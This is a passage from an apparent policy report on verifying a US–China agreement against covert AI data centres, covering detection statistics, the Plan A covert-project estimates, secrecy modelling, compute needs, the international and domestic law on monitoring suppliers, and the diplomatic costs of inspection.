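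Several of the evasion methods described earlier can remove evidence from several sources at once. Stockpiling before signing removes the transformer order, the chiller order and the payments for both. Splitting the project into small sites hides it from both transformer makers and satellites. An instruction to state-controlled manufacturers to leave certain orders out of their reports can cover a whole industry. Spying may have the same weakness, since one security service protects all these firms. The CIA's losses in China between 2010 and 2012 may have come from a single compromised system for contacting sources.

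Monitors' own assumptions can also make every channel fail at once. Nobody was looking for calutrons in Iraq, so even extensive reporting on the magnets would have helped little. If analysts today assume that a covert project must be a single 500-megawatt site, they will miss fifty small ones, whichever channel they use.

A second year of silence from suppliers is weaker evidence of absence than the first, because a stockpile that hid the project from them in the first year will probably still hide it in the second. The second year does add some evidence, since staff leave and equipment breaks, but the monitor can't multiply the yearly chances of missing the project as if each year were an independent search.

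Sources outside the suspected state are more likely to fail independently of each other. A Korean factory's order book, an importer's customs entry in Singapore and a satellite image don't depend on one ministry in Beijing. But a project that buys everything from domestic suppliers won't appear in the factory's order book or the customs records.

An agreement would give monitors one chance to measure part of this. When each state declares its data centres, the other could check how many its channels had already found, and whether the channels had missed the same ones. If five independent channels each had a 40% chance of finding a site, only about 8% of the declared sites should be new to the monitor. If 40% were new, the channels would clearly share a weakness. This test would overstate the monitor's ability to find hidden sites, because most owners of lawful sites hadn't been trying to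 hide them, but a poor result would still be informative.

### When lawful sites set off alarms

In practice, a monitor of a large economy will almost always find something suspicious. Suppose a country has 1,000 lawful sites, such as ordinary data centres, smelters and chip factories, whose purchases resemble those of an AI facility. If each site independently has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the monitor will get 20 false leads on average, and the chance of getting none is about one in 600 million.

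In the formula, "no sign" must therefore mean that investigators have checked and cleared every lead. With the prior of 20% and five independent channels, the monitor can expect 20 false leads and 0.18 real ones, so fewer than one lead in a hundred is real. Inspecting all 20 would use up the yearly allowance of inspections for one country in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Investigators who clear 20 innocent sites in a row will probably clear the next one too easily. If they accept a real project's cover story a quarter of the time, the overall detection probability falls from 92% to 69%, and the chance that a project remains rises from 2% to 7%. A 30% chance of a common failure would be equally bad.

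The monitor could raise its threshold to flag fewer sites, but it would then miss more projects. Suppose a stricter rule cuts the error rate to 0.5%, leaving five false leads, but each channel detects a project only 25% of the time. Five independent channels would together detect a project 76% of the time, and if all five were silent, the chance that a project exists would still be 6%. Whether the stricter rule is better depends on how well investigators would have handled the 15 false leads it removes.

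All these detection rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often supplier monitoring would catch a covert AI project. The nearest evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling, which ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that is detected is uncertain. The IAEA concludes that some countries have no undeclared nuclear material, but its access rights in those countries reduce the risk that its checks all fail for the same reason.

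### The Plan A estimate

"Covert AI Projects", a supplement to *AI 2040* that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is the fullest published attempt to quantify a covert AI project. It covers cheating on Plan A, the US–Chinese deal that *AI 2040* recommends. The forecasters have since revised the supplement, and the figures here come from what they and their readers said in online discussion after its release.

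The model first estimates how many chips China could divert, assuming that China begins a year before the deal and that both China and the United States competently carry out their own plans. Under these assumptions, China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with 80% confidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, equivalent to three of the example sites.

This estimate covers what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American agencies might still know of a missing shipment, an odd transformer order and an engineer who has talked about the project. The estimate is therefore less useful for judging whether suppliers would show no sign at all.

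Astral Codex Ten's summary has the forecasters tracing 98.5% of existing chips and describes the remaining 1.5% as a share of China's computing, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's. The forecasters put the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts China's share at about 8% before the deal. That is 16 million H100e, so the median diversion would be roughly 9% of China's total. A monitor with accurate Chinese sales records would notice that much more easily than a loss of 1.5%.

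The median also does not account for any detection once the deal is in force. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the forecasters use a smaller figure of about 500,000 H100e, which is 0.25% of the world total and the same size as the example site. They place this compute under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply power without a new grid connection and so remove one sign a monitor might look for.

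The AI Futures Project thinks the other side would very likely find a project of that size with existing methods, but it is less sure of this than of what would be possible later. In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040, a decade after the deal begins, that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and AI systems that can check private records without revealing them. Their confidence relies partly on tools that don't exist yet. One of the forecasters gives lie detectors of the kind described about a two-thirds chance of being invented under those conditions.

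In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blogger's survey of responses, one of the forecasters wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best lawful AI models for its research, because the companies running them would monitor users' requests. The forecaster gave such a project around a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

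That 10% differs from the chance that the project stays hidden, because a project could escape detection for the whole decade and still have too few chips to reach that level. The forecaster also gave about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then, so on these numbers politics threatens the deal more than secret data centres do.

In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says the team is still unsure whether companies can prevent the theft of model weights, which could let a covert project skip much of the work. The team is also unsure how much a project could gain through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and whether governments could do something soon that would make covert projects much harder. Larsen expects that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

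The estimate rests on assumptions rather than measurement, and it is useful mainly because it states them, so that others can change them. If American agencies were less than competent, or China began two years ahead, the diversion could be larger, and no past case shows by how much.

### How long thousands of people keep a secret

A large project also has to keep its staff quiet. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, modelled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). In his model, everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes corrected the paper soon after it appeared, because the original equation allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as the people involved died, which a running total can't do. If a constant number of people $N$ know the secret for $t$ years, the chance of at least one leak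 is

$$L = 1 - (1-p)^{Nt}.$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three secrets that came out: the NSA's internet surveillance, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. The lowest estimate, from the NSA case, was about four in a million per person per year.

Building the example site would take roughly 5,000 people. If all of them knew its purpose for three years, the lowest estimate gives

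$$L = 1 - (1 - 0.000004)^{15{,}000} \approx 6\%.$$

The FBI case gives a rate about sixty times higher, which raises the chance of a leak from 6% to about 97%. That range is too wide to plan with. Most labourers would also not know what they were building. If only 300 people understood the purpose, the two rates would give chances of 0.4% and about 19%.

The cases probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are, because they include only secrets that were exposed. All three are also American, and the people who revealed them could go to newspapers that were free to publish, which a Chinese engineer could not do at home.

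Discovery by a spy service differs from the event Grimes modelled. An engineer who would never speak in public might talk privately to a foreign officer in exchange for money or a new life abroad. The service can also intercept a message or read a staff roster, so it may learn about the project without anyone deciding to betray it. It can also use fragments that wouldn't count as leaks in Grimes's sense, such as the number of cooling units in a warehouse.

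These differences suggest that a spy service would learn of a project sooner than the public would. But counter-intelligence officers work to stop spies, and nobody worked in that way to stop the people who eventually leaked at Tuskegee. The formula also assumes that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others', whereas a good security service might keep all 5,000 quiet and a bad one might let several talk at once.

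Iraq's nuclear programme, which involved about 27,000 people over ten years, provides a rough check on the model. If all of them had known the secret throughout, even the lowest leak rate would imply a two-thirds chance of a public leak. Yet in 1990 American agencies still didn't know how large the programme was. One case can't refute the model, but it is a reason not to rely on a large staff alone to expose a project.

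### How small a project still matters

The monitor only needs to rule out a hidden project large enough to threaten the other side. Researchers disagree by several orders of magnitude about how large that is.

The forecasters think a project of 500,000 H100e would be too slow to be decisive for many years. Larsen gives their estimate that an AI developer with ten times less computing power for research would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold cut, a project with $R$ times less computing power is slower by a factor of

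$$6^{\log_{10} R}.$$

For $R = 30$, work that takes a leading company one year would take the covert project about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22 years across the interval.

One reader of the scenario asked the AI Futures Project why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. The reader had calculated that unrestricted companies would have reached superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause, and that the covert project would reach it around 2044. The forecasters answered that computing power drives progress and that the covert project would have very little of it.

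The answer depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. Under the same formula, a project with three times as many chips would progress about 2.3 times faster. If a project with 500,000 H100e takes 14 years, one with 1.5 million, the supplement's median, would take about six and finish around 2036, before the end of the plan. The forecasters would reply that a larger project is more likely to be found. That is reasonable, but their case then depends on detection as well as slowness.

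The main objection concerns leaked algorithms. Under Plan A, companies must publish their research, and governments then forbid the techniques they think too dangerous. Forethought points out that a state breaking the deal could adopt all the forbidden techniques at once, without having to steal them.

This is one of the forecasters' main reasons for wanting lawful AI to improve through more chips instead of better algorithms, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Forethought leans towards holding chips fixed and letting algorithms improve slowly, but accepts that this would leak more to covert projects. To limit this, it suggests tighter security, a preference for algorithms that work only at very large scale, and software tailored so closely to lawful hardware that it runs badly on anything else.

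A sudden breakthrough could also reduce the size of the project needed. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked how the model accounted for a covert team that found a more brain-like design. One of the forecasters replied that such leaps have been rare at small scale, and that he would worry more if there were a reason to expect much more effort to find them. Plan A itself seems to provide such a reason, since by the mid-2030s it has vast numbers of AI systems at the level of top human experts, many of them working on AI safety. Inspectors would monitor those systems, but any general insight that reached the published research would be available to everyone.

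Even without a breakthrough, ordinary progress reduces the computing a covert project needs. The table shows this at two rates for a task that requires 500,000 H100e when an agreement begins. At the faster rate, which Scher and Thiergart cite, the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The slower rate, a halving every two years, only illustrates what strict limits on research might achieve.

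| Years after the agreement | Needed at the faster rate (H100e) | Power with B200s | Needed at the slower rate (H100e) | Power with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500–585 MW | 500,000 | 500–585 MW |
| 2 | 56,000 | 56–65 MW | 250,000 | 250–290 MW |
| 4 | 6,200 | 6–7 MW | 125,000 | 125–145 MW |
| 6 | 700 | under 1 MW | 62,500 | 63–73 MW |

At the faster rate, the task can run on an ordinary industrial grid connection within four years, without a large transformer. Watching electrical suppliers would then be nearly useless for detecting it. At the slower rate, the site would still need substantial electrical equipment after six years. How long suppliers remain informative therefore depends on both whether the agreement slows research and how well anyone watches the suppliers.

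Household electronics are not yet a way to avoid specialised suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites forecasters' estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world. The largest successful training run spread across many places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

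A fixed hidden stock also matters less if everyone else is allowed to keep adding computing power. Forethought calculates from the forecasters' figures that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A and another 100-fold by 2040. The share held by a hidden project of 500,000 H100e would fall from about one part in 400 of the total to one part in four million. Under a complete halt, lawful computing wouldn't grow, and the project would keep its share while its algorithms improved. For this reason, one of the forecasters said that 100,000 hidden chips might give a state a real advantage under a halt but would give it little under Plan A. Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to such a halt, so its monitors would have to look for projects too small for most equipment suppliers to notice.

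Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion drew the opposite conclusion about a halt. A covert AI would have to build robots, factories or weapons before it could defeat anyone, and these would be conspicuous in a world without advanced AI. Under Plan A, it might instead take over some of the vast existing industry of lawful computing and robots. This participant put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. If the prior probability of a covert project were 20% and the chance of detecting it were 70%, there would still be a 7% chance that one existed after a search found nothing.

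Chip wear is also a problem for a project that needs 14 years. If chips mostly fail after about five years, as the same participant thought, the project would have to replace its whole stock at least twice, and each replacement would give a supplier another chance to notice. A project that finished in six years might manage with the chips it had stockpiled.

Any claim that no project exists should therefore state the size of project it covers and the date it applies to. Suppose monitoring would have a 92% chance of catching a project of 500,000 H100e but only a 20% chance of catching one of 10,000. If each project had a 20% chance of existing before the search, finding nothing would lower that chance to 2% for the large project and 17% for the small one. If better algorithms later allowed 10,000 H100e to do the same work as 500,000 had, a government relying on that search would have to use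 the 17% figure.

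## What the law permits and forbids

Suppose an American official wants details of the nine transformers that the Chinese metals company ordered from a Korean factory. The factory could report the order under a treaty. South Korea could use its own law to make the factory disclose the order, then share the details with Washington. Or an American agency could secretly read the factory's files. Different law governs each route, and governments disagree most about the last.

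### Asking suppliers and compelling them

A treaty binds states, so a government that signs one usually has to pass a law before its companies must report anything. Once South Korea has passed such a law, the factory can lawfully report the sale even if its contract with the buyer promised secrecy. China would have little legal ground to object, because South Korea has authority over the Korean firm that made the sale.

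A government can also demand information from its own companies without a treaty. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip makers around the world about their inventories, delivery times and largest customers. The request was voluntary, but the commerce secretary warned American companies that she could use the Defense Production Act to make them answer. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix responded but withheld confidential details about their customers.

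In October 2023, President Biden used the same act to require reports of any AI computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100e. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because a government can create or end a reporting duty this quickly, the other side has good reason to want one written into a treaty. The US government also can't order a factory in Korea to disclose its records unless the company has a presence in the United States.

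### Reading a foreign supplier's files in secret

No general treaty forbids peacetime spying, though nearly every country punishes foreigners who spy there. The best-known statement on cyber espionage is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding text by independent experts. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited institute in Estonia, invited them to write it. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the manual's rule that such spying "does not per se violate international law", although "the method by which it is carried out might do so".

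An agency that crashed a factory's production line while copying its order book might break international law by causing that damage. Most of the experts thought that an otherwise unlawful operation stays unlawful even when its purpose is espionage, but a minority thought that espionage creates an exception for some operations.

The main dispute is whether entering a computer in another country breaches that country's sovereignty even when nothing breaks. Governments have published quite different answers.

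| Government | Position | Copying an order book from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on coercive intervention | Not unlawful in itself |
| United States, 2021 | International law contains no absolute ban on remote operations | Probably lawful if it has little effect |
| Canada, 2022 | Sovereignty is a binding rule, but cyber espionage does not breach it | Not unlawful in itself |
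| France, 2019 | A state's unauthorised entry into French systems may breach sovereignty | Possibly unlawful |
| African Union, 2024 | Any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory is unlawful | Unlawful |

The American position, as CCDCOE reproduces it, is clearest for operations with trivial effects or none. Copying a sales ledger fits that description well because the factory keeps the original. States that reject this argument object to the intrusion itself. Widespread spying doesn't settle whether it is legal, because governments that spy rarely claim a legal right to do so.

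When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any country abusing verification rights to infringe its sovereignty, including through espionage or human intelligence. American negotiators should expect China to raise the same objection when negotiating an AI agreement.

The supplier's location also matters. If an American agency hacks the Korean factory, it enters computers on South Korean territory, and China can't waive South Korea's rights. An agent who secretly copies the files inside the factory has a weaker legal case than a hacker in Maryland, because most of the Tallinn experts thought this kind of physical presence breached sovereignty.

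In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal commercial secrets for their companies' competitive advantage, and the G20 made a similar commitment. A monitor searching for undeclared data centres has a different purpose. But a Korean manufacturer's prices and customer list would be valuable to its American rivals, so the monitor would need to keep this information from them for that distinction to be credible.

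According to CCDCOE, the prevailing view is that customary international law still doesn't prohibit economic cyber espionage as such. There is also no agreement that the World Trade Organization's rules protect trade secrets from a foreign state's spies. It is unclear whether the Korean factory could sue the United States.

### Spying on a negotiating partner

Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its government offices in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over gas and oil beneath the Timor Sea. It later began an arbitration, arguing that the spying invalidated the resulting $40 billion treaty because Australia hadn't negotiated in good faith, according to HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014). In December 2013, Australian agents searched the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers and took documents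 and data. Timor-Leste then sued Australia at the International Court of Justice.

The International Court of Justice's order of March 2014 in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* concerned the seized papers and did not decide whether the bugging was lawful. The judges found it "plausible" that a state has a right to conduct arbitration or negotiations without interference from the other side, including a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers. They thought this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states, a principle in the United Nations Charter.

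Australia's attorney-general had promised to keep the papers from anyone working on the Timor Sea dispute but reserved the right to use them for national security. The judges presumed that he would keep his promise but still saw a risk that officials who read the papers for security purposes might let the contents reach others. They ordered Australia, by twelve votes to four, to keep the papers sealed and to ensure that nobody used them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. They also ordered it, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

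The court never reached a final judgment. It adjourned the hearings due in September 2014 so that the two governments could seek a settlement, according to LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia*. Australia returned the papers in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case. Timor-Leste ended the disputed treaty in 2017, while a separate conciliation was still under way. No tribunal ruled on whether espionage had made the treaty invalid.

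This case gives little support to a claim that spying on suppliers is unlawful, because a transformer factory's order book is very different from a state's legal advice. The case would matter more if the United States obtained China's legal advice about a disputed inspection. An agency with access to a state-owned contractor's email system might find that advice alongside the delivery records. The judges' doubts about Australia suggest that a court might not accept an internal promise to keep the advice separate from the records.

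Timor-Leste's argument could also apply to spying before an agreement begins. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw its consent if a negotiating partner obtained that consent through fraud. But secretly learning a partner's position isn't obviously the same as deceiving that partner, and spying on suppliers to estimate how many chips a country has seems even further from fraud.

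### What the protection of national technical means covers

Arms-control treaties protect some intelligence collection without calling it spying. In SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Each also promised, in the wording reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had very similar terms. Under Article X, in the U.S. Department of State's *New START* (2010), each party undertook:

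- to use national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law"
- "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party"
- not to use concealment measures that impede verification by those means.

Neither article defines national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Richard Helms, then head of American intelligence, explaining in 1971 that the vagueness was deliberate. It protected American methods, and the Soviet Union refused to agree explicitly to anything that looked like an infringement of its territory.

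*Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a once top-secret RAND report that the US government released in 2025, interprets "national technical means" narrowly, as reconnaissance satellites and a few large radars on the ground. Perry thought the word "technical" implicitly excluded classical espionage, which the Soviet Union had consistently rejected as a permitted means. Yet he also thought that intercepted messages, defectors or spies were probably the only feasible way to detect early preparations for production. On this reading, the treaties did not protect the spying that supplier monitoring would need.

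Hacking is at least a technical method, but the clause protects only collection that already complies with international law. The American government could claim that the clause protects reading an order book remotely, while a state that shares the African Union's view would answer that the clause never covered it. William Harris warned in *Breakout Part I*, a companion draft for RAND, that the same condition left even satellites open to challenge. Soviet writers had distinguished permissible observation from illegal espionage in space since 1960.

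Harris also pointed out that the clause protected only checks on the treaty's own limits. If American spies read Huawei's files to count AI chips and also learned about its military contracts, the clause would protect at most the counting of chips.

A treaty promise not to interfere with monitoring makes little sense if it covers hacking. A satellite keeps working unless someone blinds or jams it, but a hacker may depend on a software flaw that the factory's next update will fix, so installing the update could violate the treaty. Governments are unlikely to accept that for a transformer factory, let alone a chip maker.

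The ban on concealment could be more useful. A false order book, or a front company set up to mislead inspectors, is deliberate concealment in the ordinary sense. An AI agreement could name these practices and exempt normal business secrecy. SALT I made a comparable exception for existing construction practices.

Scher and colleagues go further than these treaties by including "cyber" in their draft's definition of national technical means. A party that accepted it could hardly argue that all hacking for verification was forbidden. But the draft keeps the treaties' condition about international law, and its definition doesn't distinguish a government computer from a private supplier's. Another article allows cyber sabotage against dangerous AI projects as a last resort, so a factory that discovered an intruder would have trouble telling whether the intruder was there to read customers' orders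 or to prepare an attack.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, without an American response to Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Wilson notes in *A New Era* that the treaty's promise of non-interference ended with it. China was never a party to either treaty, so an AI agreement would have to establish any such protection between Washington and Beijing from scratch.

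### Chinese law on supplier information

A wider version of China's Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. It covers stealing or illegally supplying documents and data related to "national security and interests", as well as state secrets. The law doesn't define these interests precisely, so a supplier can't easily tell in advance whether its delivery list is covered.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It also restricts the export of data that the state considers important. A treaty's inspection agency might be neither a court nor a law-enforcement body, but cautious factory managers would still want permission before answering its questions.

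Chinese authorities acted against several foreign-linked research firms in 2023:

- Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, had its Beijing office raided in March. Police detained five Chinese employees, and officials later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting statistical surveys without approval. The last of the employees left detention two years after the raid.
- Chinese police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, an American consultancy, in April.
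- Security officers searched offices of Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts, in May. State television said that foreign clients had used such experts to obtain secrets.
- In December, the Foreign Ministry sanctioned Kharon, an American data firm, over its research into Xinjiang.

These cases don't establish a single legal limit, and the public evidence in several of them is thin. The Mintz case is especially relevant because officials could fine the firm under rules on surveys, without having to call its research espionage.

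Article 13 of China's April 2026 regulation on supply chain security applies to anyone who gathers supply-chain information in China in violation of Chinese law. The law firm Zhong Lun's guide, *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, which includes an English translation, describes this as an explicit ban on unauthorised investigations. The law firm CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* argues that the article adds no new prohibition and connects such research to existing laws on espionage and data. The translated text supports CMS's reading, because the article applies only if a person is already violating some other rule.

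That does little to reassure a foreign company, because CMS says it is unclear whether Article 13 could cover ordinary factory audits and questionnaires about raw materials. If the Korean transformer maker sent an employee to the Chinese smelter to ask for its rectifier contract, as the monitoring scheme described earlier might require, the employee could face the same uncertainty. A report sent from Korea about a sale recorded there should be safer, since Article 13 covers activities within China.

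A company could also face penalties for acting on what it learns. Article 15 lets Chinese authorities investigate foreign firms that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese customers and cause or threaten substantial harm to China's supply chains. If the Korean factory refused to deliver until the smelter explained its order, Beijing could restrict the factory's trade or investment in China. The commerce ministry issued procedures for supply-chain security investigations in June, according to Akin's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026).

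The same regulation helps the Chinese government collect this kind of information itself. It directs ministries to list critical sectors, track the stability of their supply channels and share information about them. If transformers or AI chips are on that list, the government will hold much of the data that a treaty monitor would want. A Chinese law implementing the treaty could authorise officials to give the data to inspectors, who would still have to check that it was complete.

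### American law on supplier information

American law can also protect a supplier's customer list. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A customer list counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and the company takes reasonable steps to protect it. The law exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government agencies, and the main computer-crime statute exempts authorised American intelligence work. American law may therefore allow an American spy to read a Korean supplier's order book, even though a Chinese spy would be committing a crime by doing the same in Ohio.

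Information that the US government obtains lawfully can still be hard to share. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so Congress would probably have to authorise them to send American suppliers' reports to an international agency. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe a supplier compensation if it promises to keep the supplier's data secret and then passes it to a competitor.

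The Constitution also limits how officials collect such records. The Supreme Court upheld bank reporting duties in 1974, which suggests that Congress could require transformer makers to report large sales. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court rejected a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. Officials wanting a transformer maker's whole order book would probably have to offer that chance.

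Inspections of private buildings raise a harder problem, which the United States faced when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace whose owner refuses. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it therefore required two kinds of warrant for owners who refuse:

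- For a routine inspection of a declared plant, officials need an administrative warrant, which can rest on a neutral inspection plan.
- For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

Suppose China finds that a metals company in Ohio has bought nine large transformers and no declared data centre explains them. That purchase alone probably wouldn't persuade an American judge that the company's building contains evidence of a crime, but it might if combined with an order for 200 chillers and a sworn statement from an electrician. Congress would first have to make undeclared AI facilities a crime, because otherwise there would be no offence to establish probable cause for. On a military base, the government itself could consent to the search.

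Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours of the council's call for a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, and lets the host take account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches. Without similar flexibility, an AI treaty would either be hard for the United States to ratify or commit it to inspections that its courts might block.

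### What a treaty could make lawful

The simplest improvement would be for every member state to pass a reporting law that names the covered products, sets thresholds and overrides private confidentiality agreements. China would also need to state that a report to the treaty's agency is neither espionage nor an illegal export of data. Otherwise, a Chinese supplier could be unable to obey the reporting law without breaking China's laws on espionage or data exports.

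Treaty members could go further and agree to let one another's agencies read the order systems of listed suppliers. Their consent would remove the sovereignty objection between them. But a supplier that knows foreign inspectors can read its files can keep its sensitive orders elsewhere, so this would work much like mandatory reporting. Members could instead consent to secret intrusion into unnamed companies. That would preserve surprise, but a government could hardly accept it without exposing its own industry, and countries outside the treaty could still object.

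Confidentiality rules would need to be stronger than those in Scher and colleagues' draft. They cite the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets as a model and note that its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. But the agency in their draft must give the United States and China everything it receives. That requirement conflicts with another paragraph of the same article, which says the agency must hide a whistleblower's identity unless disclosure is strictly necessary. If a Chinese cooling engineer reports a hidden site, Beijing could identify her from an unfiltered copy of her report.

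The same rule would discourage foreign intelligence services from helping. As Scher and colleagues explain, these services commonly share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. South Korea could not impose that condition on the agency if China received every file. A workable treaty would let the agency withhold sources and ordinary customer lists, and tell the two governments only about the orders it couldn't explain.

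Protecting people who report violations requires changing criminal law as well as employment law. An American statute from 2016 protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't mention foreign inspectors. Congress could add the treaty's agency easily enough, but a Chinese engineer would need an exception to laws on espionage and state secrets, which the Chinese government would find much harder to grant.

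The draft makes this even harder by protecting people who report to "the coalition or a Party". Read literally, a Chinese supplier's employee who gave American officials credible evidence of a violation would be a whistleblower, and punishing her would breach the treaty. The draft comes close to legalising one kind of human spying, provided the source acts in good faith and has evidence of a violation. A clerk who sold the CIA a factory's entire order book in case it was useful would probably not be protected. China might accept the protection more readily if it covered only reports to the international agency.

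Managed access could make supplier inspections acceptable to companies and governments that would refuse an open search. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which what a state reveals to show compliance may also make it less secure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. At a transformer factory, inspectors could see each unit's size, serial number, delivery date and address, while the company hid its prices and designs.

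## Diplomatic and ethical costs

Inspectors at a transformer factory would check delivery addresses that would also be useful to a saboteur. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because access that lets a rival confirm compliance also tends to reveal weaknesses. A state that fears attack may prefer an expensive arms race to granting that access.

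### Why states refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model of two states, one of which might cheat. In each period, cheating costs $k$ and has a chance $\lambda$ of producing a new weapon, which would leave the cheat better off by $G$ than if it were punished. The deal itself gives it up to $S$ more than punishment would. It loses that if it succeeds, because success is obvious, or if the monitor catches it first, which has a chance $\tau$. Ignoring the discount on future gains, the state will keep its word if

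$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

With the invented values $S = 10$, $G = 30$ and $k = 1$, if cheating has a 20% chance of working in each period, the monitor needs at least a 38% chance of catching it. If cheating has a 30% chance of working, the monitor needs at least a 71% chance. Faster cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI because a hidden facility may need only six months of training.

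An inspection scheme requires a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or outbuild its rival than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no scheme will work, even when both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman's cases fit their theory well, but they chose the cases themselves, and domestic politics mattered in all of them.

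Spying on suppliers needs no consent, but an order book contains much more than the evidence a monitor needs. A maker of large electrical transformers sells to power companies, ports and military bases. To rule out one secret data centre, the monitor would look through all these customers' addresses, and could learn which of them had bought a spare. When replacements take two years or more, this information would help an attacker choose what to destroy first, since sites without a spare would take longest to repair.

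Saboteurs have attacked suppliers before. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the efforts to disarm Iraq, describes how, in 1979, Israeli agents attacked the facilities in southern France that had produced reactor cores for Iraq. They also destroyed an Italian supplier's offices in Rome. After Israel bombed the reactor itself in 1981, Saddam Hussein told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Iraq later went back to German companies for centrifuge equipment, but his instruction shows that sabotage can make monitoring harder by giving the target a reason to stop using the suppliers that outsiders can see.

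How much a state loses by opening its records depends on what else they contain. Coe and Vaynman expect the loss to be greatest where the government or the army owns the relevant sites and keeps most of its affairs secret. China would therefore risk more than South Korea by opening a transformer maker's files. If the United States read those files without asking, China couldn't limit what the Americans took.

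### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than results from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

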